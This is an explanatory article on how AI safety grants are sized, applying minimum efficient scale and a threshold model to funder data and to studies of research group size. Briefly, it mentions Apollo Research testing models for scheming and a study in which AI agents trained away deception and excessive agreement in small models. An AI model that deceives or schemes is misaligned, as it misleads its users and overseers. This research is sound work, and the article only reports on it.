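# Minimum efficient scale and the case against thinly spread AI safety grants

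## How AI safety grants are sized, and what minimum efficient scale means

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. AI companies do some of this work. Universities, nonprofit institutes and independent researchers do much of the rest, and many of them depend on grants from a few philanthropic funders. The grants vary enormously in size. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, gives as little as $100, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders. In the same year Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, approved $160 million for one new organisation, Resolution.

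People in the field disagree about whether AI safety funding should go out in many small grants or a few large ones. Critics of small grants say they leave research teams too small to make progress, use up the time of scarce grantmakers, and scatter the few people able to supervise research. Defenders argue that a few large grants entrench weak research agendas (the connected questions and methods a team pursues over several years) and leave nobody able to hold grantees or funders to account.

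### Minimum efficient scale

The charge about team size rests on an idea from industrial economics. A bakery might pay $3,000 a month for its premises and one oven, however much it bakes, plus $1 per loaf for flour and labour. Each loaf would then cost $4 at 1,000 loaves a month and $2 at 3,000. If the oven can bake at most 10,000 loaves a month, the lowest possible cost is $1.30 per loaf. A bakery with twice the premises and two ovens, baking 20,000 loaves, also pays $1.30 per loaf, so growing past 10,000 brings no further saving.

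Those 10,000 loaves are the bakery's minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which the average cost per unit is as low as it can be. Eastern Illinois University's *Minimum Efficient Scale* describes the same point as the output at which the long-run average cost curve becomes horizontal. OpenStax's *7.5 Costs in the Long Run* defines the long run as the period over which all costs are variable, so a firm with a one-year lease reaches its long run only after the year is up. In practice the point is often blurred, and Riley (2011), in *A2 Micro*, prefers to speak of a range of outputs.

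Riley also ties minimum efficient scale to the ratio of fixed to variable costs. Fixed costs are what the bakery pays before it bakes anything. A small producer has a large cost disadvantage only when fixed costs are high relative to variable costs. If the premises and oven cost $300 a month instead of $3,000, a loaf would cost $1.30 at 1,000 loaves and $1.03 at 10,000, so the small bakery's disadvantage would shrink from $2.70 a loaf to 27 cents.

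In research, minimum efficient scale is the smallest team budget that gives the most research per dollar. A team has to cover fixed costs, such as management, accounting and basic computing, before it can do any research. A team below the minimum efficient scale can still do good work, just as the small bakery still bakes bread at $4 a loaf, but it gets less for each dollar. This is a weaker claim than saying that a team below a certain size achieves nothing, and evidence for one claim does not establish the other.

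### What counts as output and cost

Research has no natural unit of output, so funders use proxies. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a payout report of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), contains one of the more candid attempts. The fund was known for small grants to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Adam Gleave, then one of its managers, estimated that an extra $20,000 a year for a poorly paid doctoral student would buy two to eight more productive hours a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. For the median junior safety researcher, he would happily have paid $50 an hour but was inclined not to pay $200. He added that the price he would pay could be four times higher or lower depending on the candidate.

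Gleave described research output, as opposed to hours of input, in notional "units". He wrote that he would prefer ten researchers producing 1.1 units each to eleven producing one unit each, even though both groups produce eleven units in total. He preferred the smaller group because each extra person adds communication overhead to a field, and because the field's reputation depends partly on the average reputation of the people in it.

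Citations are another stand-in. One applicant's earlier papers, in a different field, had drawn only six, and Gleave relied more on his own reading of the applicant's recent AI work. A third measure is later fundraising. Manifund is a platform on which donors and chosen individuals fund public proposals. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) values an early stake of $143,000 in one research organisation at $7.6 million, because a much larger funder later backed the organisation that it merged into. That figure reflects what other funders came to believe, and is only indirect evidence about the research. No one can directly observe the output that everyone ultimately cares about, a lower chance of catastrophe.

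The wide spread of results adds to the difficulty. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to return little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest, a pattern known as heavy-tailed returns. The average cost of a "unit" in any sample of teams therefore depends mainly on whether the sample includes one of the successes. The bakery's cost curve is still useful for reasoning about research teams, but estimating such a curve for them from data would be very hard.

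Cost is easier to count, but the grant amount leaves out other people's time. In 2021 the LTFF gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at another institute, was also mentoring him informally for about an hour a week, which the $60,000 didn't cover. The grantee's accounts also omit the hours that grantmakers spend on an application. A project can therefore look cheap while using time that is scarce in the field.

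### Grant size and team budget

A grant is one award from one funder. A team budget is a research team's total funding from all sources. Minimum efficient scale concerns the team budget, so the size of a grant alone cannot show that a team is too small.

One funder's recommendation can be a small share of an organisation's funding, as it was for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). Of that, $719,000 was a matching pledge, payable only if outside donors also gave. FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in commitments for the year and named five principal supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). SFF's recommendation was about 3% of that total, so its size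 alone would not show whether the team was underfunded. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

The LTFF made a smaller top-up of the same kind in 2021, giving the Center for Human-Compatible AI $48,000 to hire research engineers. In the same payout report, Gleave described the center as the only academic lab at the time with a critical mass of people working on technical AI safety.

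Several small grants can also fund one team. Timaeus, the research organisation behind Manifund's $7.6 million valuation, started with $143,000 given in August 2023 by four regrantors, who are individuals chosen to make grants from a budget on their own judgment. They gave about $36,000 each on average. Timaeus later merged with Resolution. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, received $335,000 from three regrantors in 2023, but it already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, so the regrants alone greatly understate its funding.

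Adding up a lab's grants can overstate its budget. When the LTFF gave David Krueger up to $200,000 for a new lab at Cambridge, it agreed with SFF that the first $120,000 of any later SFF money for him would go back to the LTFF. An SFF grant of up to that amount would have added nothing to the lab's budget. Some teams also share fixed costs. Eight of SFF's 88 recommendations in 2025 list one charity, Ashgro, as the recipient of all or half of the money. When a charity like this handles the accounts for several projects, none of them has to pay for its own accountant, which lowers the minimum efficient scale.

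### The funders in 2025 and 2026

The table follows Manifund's edition of 1 November 2026. The average grant is the 2025 total divided by the number of grants. A dash means Manifund gives no figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1.8M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | – | – | $200M |
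| SFF | $35M | 88 | $390,000 | $64M |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | – | – | up to $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (urgent gaps) | about $15M | – | – | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences (academic research) | $10M | 27 | $370,000 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 projects | $41,000 | $8M |
| LTFF, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $58,000 | $4M |
| OpenAI Foundation (owns a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | 0 | – | $250M |
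| Astralis Foundation (Europe and Asia) | – | – | – | $100M |
| Lightcone Commons (pooled funding rounds) | $0 | 0 | – | $45M |
| BlueDot Impact | close to $0 | – | – | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (individuals and new groups) | – | – | – | about $10M |

Many of these numbers are uncertain. Coefficient Giving's total is the sum of public grants from two of its funds, and the organisation keeps adding and re-dating entries. Coefficient Giving itself reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. The 2025 figure for the Tactical Opportunities Fund is an estimate, as are the 2026 figures for the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and GTR. Manifund extrapolated the 2026 totals for itself and BlueDot from ten months of giving, and Longview has since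 taken down the page with its $200 million target.

SFF's figures are firmer, but they include money for other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about 86% of the money under AI. Also, $9.7 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended was in matching pledges.

Grant sizes also vary widely around each funder's average. Half of SFF's 88 recommendations were below about $240,000, and the ten largest made up 38% of the money. Coefficient Giving has the largest average, but its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million.

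Manifund and the LTFF together made about a third of the grants in the table but gave only 1.5% of the money. Their combined $7 million would have funded four average Coefficient Giving grants. If small grants are wasteful, they waste little money at this scale. The objections about grantmakers' and supervisors' time are stronger, because that time depends on the number of grants and projects, and a small grant can take as much of it as a large one.

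The gap between the largest and smallest grants widened in 2026. By the autumn, Coefficient Giving had listed 88 grants from its two funds, worth $286.9 million in total, or $3.3 million each on average. The list excludes the $160 million for Resolution. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The 115 grants in SFF's main round averaged about $550,000. BlueDot's 1,181 "rapid grants", nearly all of them from 2026, averaged about $3,000, while its 95 grants to people changing careers averaged about $59,000.

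EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had put the fund's usual range at $5,000 to $200,000, with 100 to 200 grants a year. Over its lifetime, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. SFF recommended nearly as much in one round as the LTFF gave away in nine years. The LTFF had few rivals when it began in 2017, but its outgoing managers noted in *Closing the LTFF* that other funders had since set up high-volume programmes of their own. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects most grants to be below $150,000 and only rarely above $300,000.

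### Grantee concentration and funder concentration

Grantee concentration is the extent to which the money goes to a few organisations, and funder concentration is the extent to which a few funders make the decisions. Both can be measured by squaring each party's share of the total, adding the squares, and dividing one by the sum. The result is the number of equal shares that would be just as concentrated.

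SFF's 88 recommendations of 2025 were about as concentrated as 43 equal grants would be. Funding from the eight funders in the table that gave money in 2025 was more concentrated than if two funders had given equal amounts, because Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the $566 million. The figure of 43 covers only SFF's grantees, and Coefficient Giving's grants are probably more uneven in size. Still, it is fairly clear that a very few funders pay for a large number of mostly small organisations.

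Grantee concentration can therefore be low while funder concentration is high, and changing one may not change the other. Coefficient Giving could move its money into a dozen large institutes without adding any new decision-makers. Five funders could also all back the same team, as FAR.AI's principal supporters did, which would concentrate the grantees but spread the decisions across more funders. People who want larger teams don't necessarily disagree with people who want more independent funders.

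Funding looks set to become less concentrated. On the expected totals for 2026, Coefficient Giving's share falls to about 54%, and overall concentration falls to the level of about three equal funders. Much of the change depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its AI grants by November 2026, and on a target that Longview has withdrawn.

Counting funds also overstates the number of separate major donors. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's 2026 main round, and he contributes to Lightcone Commons. When donors delegate, however, a count of donors leaves out other people who influence the grants. Tallinn was SFF's only funder in 2025, but twelve evaluators each estimated how much good more money would do at each applicant, and he chose how far to defer to each evaluator. Thirteen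 people allocated Manifund's $2 million of regranting that year.

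## When a research team is too small to make progress

Critics of small grants believe that fixed costs use up too much of the money that many AI safety teams receive. Whether they are right depends on how large those costs are and how quickly returns fall once a team has covered them.

### The threshold model

Suppose a team has an annual budget x and a fixed cost F. It produces no research until x exceeds F, and then produces (x − F)^b, where b is between 0 and 1. Because b is below 1, each extra dollar above F adds less research than the one before. One possible reason is that a growing team has already hired its strongest candidates and started on its most promising problems.

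Output per dollar is (x − F)^b ÷ x. One more dollar raises output by a fraction b/(x − F) and raises cost by a fraction 1/x. Output per dollar rises while the first fraction is larger and peaks when the two are equal, at a budget of x = F/(1 − b), which is the team's minimum efficient scale.

If F is $0.4 million and b is 0.6, the peak comes at $1 million. A funder with $10 million would then get the following results from equal budgets:

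| Number of teams | Budget of each | Output of each | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $0.25M | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | $0.5M | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 10 | $1M | 0.74 | 7.4 |
| 5 | $2M | 1.33 | 6.6 |
| 2 | $5M | 2.50 | 5.0 |

The values of F and b are illustrative, not measured from real teams. With these values, forty small teams spend all their money on fixed costs and do no research. Twenty teams have some left for research, but fixed costs take $8 million of the $10 million. Two large teams pay only $0.8 million in fixed costs but still do no better than twenty, because each is far into diminishing returns.

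However, underfunding a team reduces output per dollar more than overfunding it by the same factor. In this example, a team with twice the best budget produces 10% less per dollar, and a team with half of it produces 32% less. A team with four times the best budget produces 27% less per dollar, while a team with a quarter of it produces nothing. A funder who is unsure of the right size should therefore lean towards the larger budget, provided that F is as high as $0.4 million.

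If F is close to zero, spreading the money across many small teams works better than concentrating it. With a fixed cost of $20,000, the best budget per team is $50,000, and 200 teams of that size produce 24.4 units, against 9.9 for ten teams of $1 million. The value of b matters about as much. With F at $0.4 million, raising b from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the best budget from $1 million to $2 million, and a b of 0.9 increases it to $4 million. At b = 1, returns never diminish, and one team should get all the money. Published budgets give some idea of F, but b has to come from studies of how research output grows with the size of a group or grant.

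Teams also differ in quality. Suppose one team would produce twice as much as an ordinary team at any budget. A funder should keep giving it money until another dollar there does no more good than a dollar elsewhere. With b at 0.6, that means giving it 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as much money above the fixed cost. If ordinary teams get $1 million each, the better team should get about $3.8 million. Differences in quality therefore justify unequal budgets, but don't favour large or small teams in general. The funder also has to know which team is better, which is hard when the teams are new.

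The sharp threshold is the crudest part of the model, because someone with a laptop and no administrative staff can still have a good idea. The critics' argument only requires output per dollar to be much lower at small budgets, which would also be true with a gentler curve.

### What a safety team costs

Apart Research, a nonprofit, sought $954,800 to run for about a year. According to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?*, $691,200 would pay eight full-time staff and $156,000 would cover programme costs such as lab infrastructure, research software and conference travel. The remaining $107,600 was for indirect costs and fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity holds a project's money and handles its administration. The total is about $119,000 per staff member.

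Besides the $107,600 that looks like a fixed cost, Apart would need some of its staff at any size. If two of the eight people do management and operations work that a team half as large would also need, F is about $280,000. With b at 0.6, the best budget would be $700,000, somewhat less than Apart asked for. With b at 0.7, it would be $935,000, almost exactly what Apart asked for. The split of the staff is a guess, but it suggests that $0.4 million is a reasonable order of magnitude for a small organisation with employees.

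Cost per person is a poor guide to F. Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with eight people. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 a month later, or about $192,000 per person. Apollo Research told donors that it cost more per person than independent researchers because its budget included computing, pensions, insurance, travel, visas and an office, which independent applicants usually leave out. Most of these costs rise with each new employee, so they make teams of any size more expensive and don't make small teams less efficient. The comparison also understates the cost of independent researchers, who still need insurance and somewhere to work even if their applications don't mention them.

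A team cannot easily hire an engineer for only a fifth of their time. Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, advertised for a research engineer in 2025 at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. If two theorists want to test their ideas on real models, one such hire could raise their payroll by half.

Fundraising also takes time whatever the size of the team. If the director of a three-person team spends a quarter of the year raising money, the team loses a twelfth of its labour. A thirty-person organisation would lose less than 1%. The effort doesn't grow in proportion to the money raised. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Apart gave itself 21 days to raise less than $1 million, and warned that it might otherwise have to close or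 shrink drastically.

Short grants make this worse. A team that needs two months to hire people and set up its computers gets four productive months from a six-month grant and ten from a one-year grant. When Timaeus appealed for funds in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, it had six months of money left and hoped to extend this to about a year. A team in that position has to start looking for its next grant almost as soon as it receives the last one. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* describes a further delay, "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay first.

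Better grant terms can reduce these losses without making any team bigger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) changed the terms of one of its grant programmes to ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations. A longer reserve also helps. Forethought, a research group, already had enough money for its baseline budget until mid-December 2026 when it asked for $2.4 million to continue that budget to June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand (*2025 Fundraiser*, 2025).

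### One theorist and a large laboratory

Some research has almost no fixed cost. In October 2023 one of Manifund's regrantors gave Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness, a rate of about $75,000 a year. Long needed a desk, access to models and almost no engineering time. The grant let him do research instead of applying for jobs, and a year later he founded the organisation Eleos AI.

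Practical work can also be cheap. Joseph Bloom received $25,000 from regrantors in 2023 for six months of work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He used it to release a software library that became widely used in the field. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo, later offered grants through Manifund. He said he might fund a master's student to build tests of AI models for ten hours a week over three months, at a cost of $3,000. AI Safety Camp (AISC), a remote programme in which newcomers work on research projects, put the basic cost of one edition at $126,000, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing.

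These projects are cheap partly because other people pay the fixed costs. An interpretability researcher can download a model that a company spent millions of dollars to train. A student at AISC relies on organisers and administration that serve every project in the programme.

A small team sometimes needs a large grant because its project depends on one large purchase. In January 2024 a doctoral student and an undergraduate received $190,000 from a Manifund regrantor to pay consultants for 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge. The questions became a standard test of whether developers have removed such knowledge from a model. A tenth of the money would have bought perhaps 360 questions, which might have been too few for a credible test.

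At the other extreme, Resolution has a grant of $160 million, of which $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs. It planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Even with 80 people, the grant works out at $2 million each, spread over an unstated number of years. Resolution intends to spend its computing money on small and medium-sized experiments and on tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for using their models. None of the grant pays for training large models.

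In its launch announcement, Resolution argued that a small nonprofit could not do the same work because automating research takes a great deal of engineering and because AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with outside groups that lack strong security. A security team costs roughly the same whether it protects two research programmes or ten, so a large organisation can spread the expense. This is the clearest example of a high F in AI safety, although Resolution had an interest in making the argument and published no figure for what security would cost.

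Timaeus, which merged into Resolution, does not fit the threshold model well. In its original proposal on Manifund, it expected to need six months to confirm whether its research programme was viable. If the $143,000 it raised from regrantors covered those six months, it was spending about $286,000 a year. With F at $0.4 million, it should have produced nothing. Instead, it went on to win larger grants, including $1,557,000 for operating expenses, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Timaeus was singled out after it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how most small teams do, but it shows that the threshold for mathematical work with modest experiments can be below $0.3 million.

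The minimum budget for AI safety research depends on the kind of work. It seems to be a few thousand dollars for a lone researcher using free models, a few hundred thousand for a small staffed organisation, and probably millions for a secure laboratory that automates its research. A small grant that is enough for a theorist may therefore be far too little for a new laboratory.

### Arguments over small organisations

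The threshold model represents a team only by its budget, but critics of small organisations also point to problems that more money would not solve.

Moving staff is easier within a large organisation than between small ones. A manager in a large organisation can put the right people on an urgent project within days. If those people work at five separate nonprofits, nobody has the authority to reassign them, so each has to be persuaded. An employee of a small nonprofit who wants to try a different team usually has to resign and apply for a new job, which can take two to six months, while a large organisation can let people rotate between teams.

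Small organisations also tend to have weaker operations. A founder who is good at research may never have chosen an accountant, written an employment contract or secured an office network, and can spend months learning how. Mistakes here can hurt employees and slow the research. A large organisation struggles to do all of this very well, but it can usually prevent the worst failures.

A nonprofit's board oversees its director, but its members usually serve part-time and without pay, and the people they oversee often choose them. In a large organisation, full-time managers do most of the oversight and answer to their own superiors. Splitting a 100-person organisation into twenty smaller ones replaces some of those managers with twenty part-time boards.

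Of the problems small teams face, operations has the best solution. A fiscal sponsor can take over much of this work, often for a percentage of each project's income, which turns a fixed cost into a variable one. If the fee is 10%, a project with $50,000 pays $5,000. Shared offices and specialist consultants work similarly. People who want to keep small teams can therefore accept central administration without accepting central control of the research. But sponsorship does little to improve management, and most sponsors expect a project to raise its own money, so its staff lose their jobs if the next grant doesn't arrive.

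Defenders of small organisations also say that founders work harder for something they feel is their own. This is plausible, and in the model it would make a small team more productive at any given budget. The size of the effect is unclear, since the founders who describe it are mostly those whose organisations survived. Large organisations also have disadvantages. Their researchers may hold back rough or controversial findings that could embarrass colleagues, and a lawsuit against one project can use up the money for all the others.

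If larger organisations were much more efficient, one would expect the existing ones to hire the people who now start their own. In September 2023 Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the field had plenty of unused talent and that established organisations were growing too slowly to absorb it. He had recently started Apollo and acknowledged that this biased him.

People at AI safety organisations give several reasons for the slow growth. Larger groups are harder to manage and take longer to change direction. Operational work grows with the staff, so expansion saves less overhead than outsiders expect. Each team's mistakes also affect the reputation of the rest. Companies seem to face the same problem, since they often press employees to work longer hours instead of hiring more people part-time. In the model, these are all reasons for b to be well below 1.

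Slow growth doesn't prove that growth is inefficient, because an organisation might want to expand but lack the money or managers. Apollo grew from eight people to about forty. Coefficient Giving now encourages many grantees to spend more on computing and salaries, but says that not every organisation should grow.

Starting an organisation also takes up research time, which budgets don't show. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives researchers more status, and often more pay, than people who start organisations. Many of the founders it names are researchers. When one of them starts a nonprofit, some of their research time goes to hiring and fundraising. Two researchers who start separate organisations both lose this time, but if they worked together, only one of them might have to.

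Resolution is trying to get the benefits of being both small and large. A handful of research directors will each control their own area's direction, culture and hiring, while sharing security, engineering and fundraising with the others. Resolution expects ideas to spread faster this way, since separate organisations might exchange them only every six months. It launched in June 2026, so there is no evidence yet on whether the directors can keep their independence inside one organisation.

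### AI agents and the minimum team

By 2026, AI agents could do much of the work that empirical teams hire engineers to do. That might lower the minimum size of a team, and two papers from the summer of 2026 help show by how much.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tasked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with reducing ten known faults in small language models, including deception and excessive agreement with users. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The study also gave 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to develop a method. On all seven faults that the humans tackled, the agents' best method beat the best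 human one, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage charges, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. The comparison excludes GPUs and the labour of building the system. The contest also favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it.

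Agents did not do detectably better or worse when they started from a researcher's idea, in 30 runs with one and 30 without. This is only limited evidence that a team needs very little human research skill, because Chen and colleagues had picked faults that existing tests could already measure, so people had already decided what to measure and how. They caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

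Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed that advantage. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference but not yet public. For each paper, an agent based on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model charges and separate GPU credits. Each paper's original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

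The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken GPU set-ups and needed outside help with only one technical fault. But reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both tested their early ideas on small or artificial data, gave them up too soon and never started over, although automated reviewers kept criticising their drafts. They also finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

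Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, most of the same failures appeared when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. That agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

The two results are fairly consistent. Agents can replace a good deal of engineering, but an open-ended project still needs a research lead, someone who can choose research problems and supervise others working on them. A lead who once needed two engineers may now need one or none. Neither paper tested a lead who directs agents from day to day, which is how a small team would most likely use them, so it is uncertain how many fewer engineers a team would need.

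Computing bills offset some of it. At $4 an hour, one agent running all year costs about $35,000, and five cost $175,000, more than the top of the salary range for Timaeus's engineer. A team can avoid most of this cost by running agents only when it has something to test. But when ideas are easy to produce, a team wants to run more experiments. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 150 attempts at fixing one fault would take about 75 GPU-hours of training on small models. They expect harder faults to appear only when a model works on a task for days, and each attempt at fixing one of those would cost far more.

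Access to models may become a larger obstacle than cost. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work with Anthropic, could have an agent work on an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours the agent raised its score on a test of the ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. A small independent team could not have bought that access, which gives some support to Resolution's argument about security.

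The effect of agents on the best team size is therefore unclear even in the simple model. If agents halve F from $0.4 million to $0.2 million and b stays at 0.6, the best budget falls from $1 million to $0.5 million. But agents may also raise b, because a team can spend more on computing without recruiting and managing more people. If b rises to 0.8, the best budget is $1 million again, even though starting a team costs less.

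## What studies of science say about group size and grant size

In the threshold model, b determines how quickly research output grows once a team has covered its fixed cost. Most of the evidence on b concerns university scientists. "Size" in these studies can mean the number of people in a department, in a laboratory or on a paper, or it can mean the value of a grant. A finding about one of these may not hold for the others.

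### Critical mass in university departments

A common belief in research policy is that a group needs a critical mass, a minimum size below which it does poor work or fails to survive. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, looked for such a threshold in data from the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which assessors graded university research on a scale of up to four stars. They turned each group's grades into a quality score per person using the weights in England's research funding formula, which counted four-star work seven times as much as two-star work and gave one-star work no weight. A "group" was everyone a university entered in one subject, so it was often closer to a department than to a team.

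In Kenna and Berche's model, a group's strength comes from its individual members and from the links between pairs of members. Doubling a group from five people to ten raises the number of possible pairs from 10 to 45, so quality per person rises with size as long as everyone can keep in touch with everyone else. Past a certain size, which they call the breakpoint, the group splits into subgroups, and quality per person rises more slowly or stops rising.

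They estimated the breakpoint for each subject by fitting two joined straight lines to the scores. It was 12.5 people in applied mathematics, which had 45 groups, about 25 in physics, and about 41 in the medical sciences. Pure mathematics had no visible breakpoint, so they inferred that it was at or below four people, the size of the smallest group in the data.

Kenna and Berche define critical mass as half the breakpoint, or about six people in applied mathematics and 13 in physics. They derived this algebraically by asking where one extra researcher would add most to a subject's total strength, and their data show no sudden drop in quality at that size. A newcomer to a group below the breakpoint raises the scores of all the existing members, but in a group below critical mass, too few members benefit, and the newcomer would add more to a large group. An extra applied mathematician would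 therefore add more to a large group than to a group of four, though the four may still do good research. The breakpoint is closer to minimum efficient scale than critical mass is, because quality per person rises little beyond it.

Computer science is the subject closest to most AI safety research, and its result is the least clear. Three breakpoints, at 11, 33 and 49 people, fitted the 81 groups almost equally well. Kenna and Berche suggest that computer science contains several subfields, each with its own way of working. For the breakpoint at 11, their test could not rule out a straight line with no breakpoint.

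Shaun Hendy, a New Zealand researcher, wrote a response in the NZ Herald to a companion paper on the same model. He argued that the levelling-off might come from the grading. An assessor cannot give more than the top grade, so two departments with only top-graded work get the same score even if one is far better. As groups improve, more of their work reaches the top grade and their scores flatten. In his own data on patents, networks of tens of thousands of inventors were more productive than networks of thousands.

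A ceiling on grades is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kenna and Berche found no subject in which scores kept rising until they reached the maximum. The ceiling could still make the rise in scores slow down at too small a group size, since some of a group's work reaches the top grade long before all of it does. However, it wouldn't explain why scores rise with size among small groups, which is what matters to critics of small teams.

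The rise might instead occur because good departments attract money and staff, and so grow. Kenna and Berche accept that this happens but doubt that it is the main cause. If it were, they argue, quality should rise with size, without a break, until it reaches its maximum. That argument is fairly weak, since a shortage of offices or teaching posts can stop a good department from growing. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper on the same model, acknowledges that several citation-based analyses found no evidence of a threshold below which research is poor. The differences between subjects are more believable than any one breakpoint.

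### Adding people to a laboratory

A University of Sussex study, *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015), measured individual laboratories, which are closer to research teams. The researchers emailed 2,849 scientists who ran laboratories in British biology departments, known as principal investigators (PIs). They analysed the 398 who replied and had been at the same university for five years. The average laboratory had 7.3 people, including the PI, and had published 22 papers in those five years.

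A laboratory twice as large published about 48% more papers. Its papers also appeared in more prominent journals and drew more citations each, but by less than 10% on either measure.

Cook and colleagues found that papers per person fall as a laboratory grows because the PI's own papers are averaged over more people, not because large groups become inefficient. A straight line fitted the number of papers as well as the curves they tried. On that line, a PI with no staff publishes 10.1 papers in five years and each additional member adds 1.9, so the tenth member adds as much as the second. The researchers caution that the PI's own contribution might shrink in a large laboratory, which their data could not show.

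The best group size depends on what staff cost relative to a PI. If each staff member costs half as much as a PI, the money for eight PIs working alone would pay for two laboratories, each with a PI and six staff. By the fitted line, the eight PIs would publish 81 papers and the two laboratories 43. The advantage of PIs working alone disappears when staff cost a fifth as much as a PI, but Cook and colleagues think that British staff cost more than that. They therefore favour funding more PIs, although they expect the average quality of PIs to fall as universities recruit more.

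Their conclusion assumes that money can buy more PIs. If good PIs are scarce at any salary, a funder must choose between adding staff to an existing PI's group and leaving the money unspent, and each extra member still adds about two papers.

Grant reported in *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate* that a preprint of the study put the ideal group size for producing well-cited work at 10 to 15 members. The published paper doesn't give this figure in its abstract, and its introduction says that earlier reports of an optimal group size have limited statistical support. Group size explained less than a fifth of the variation in the number of papers. One PI had published nothing in five years and another had published 177 papers.

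### Small teams and disruptive papers

Counting papers gives a minor extension of old work the same weight as the start of a new field. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to separate the two using data on 65 million papers, patents and software products. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarises their finding that teams of three or fewer more often introduced new ideas, while large teams more often developed recent, prominent ones. Small teams also tended to build on older, less popular work. Wu and his co-authors concluded that science policy should support teams of many sizes.

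Their measure, the disruption index, is (p − q) ÷ (p + q + r), where p is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, q is the number that cite both, and r is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the paper itself, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is 0.4. A high value suggests that the paper has replaced the work it was built on, while a negative value suggests that people read it as a continuation of that work.

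The disruption index is sensitive to the length of a paper's reference list. Later authors have more chances to cite a reference from a list of 60 than from a list of 20, which raises q and r and lowers the index. Large teams tend to write longer reference lists, so their papers might look less disruptive for that reason alone. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) re-analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and found that disruptiveness increased with size among teams of eight or more when the index was adjusted for journal and year.

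Two papers from October 2026 continued the argument. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) attributes the original pattern to reference lists and reports that an alternative index reverses it. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, reply that the alternative wrongly classifies work that develops existing ideas as disruptive and introduces the sensitivity to reference lists that it was meant to remove. They report that, with list length controlled for, large teams still produce more strongly developmental work. Wu is defending his own earlier result, and both papers are too recent for others to have checked them thoroughly, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

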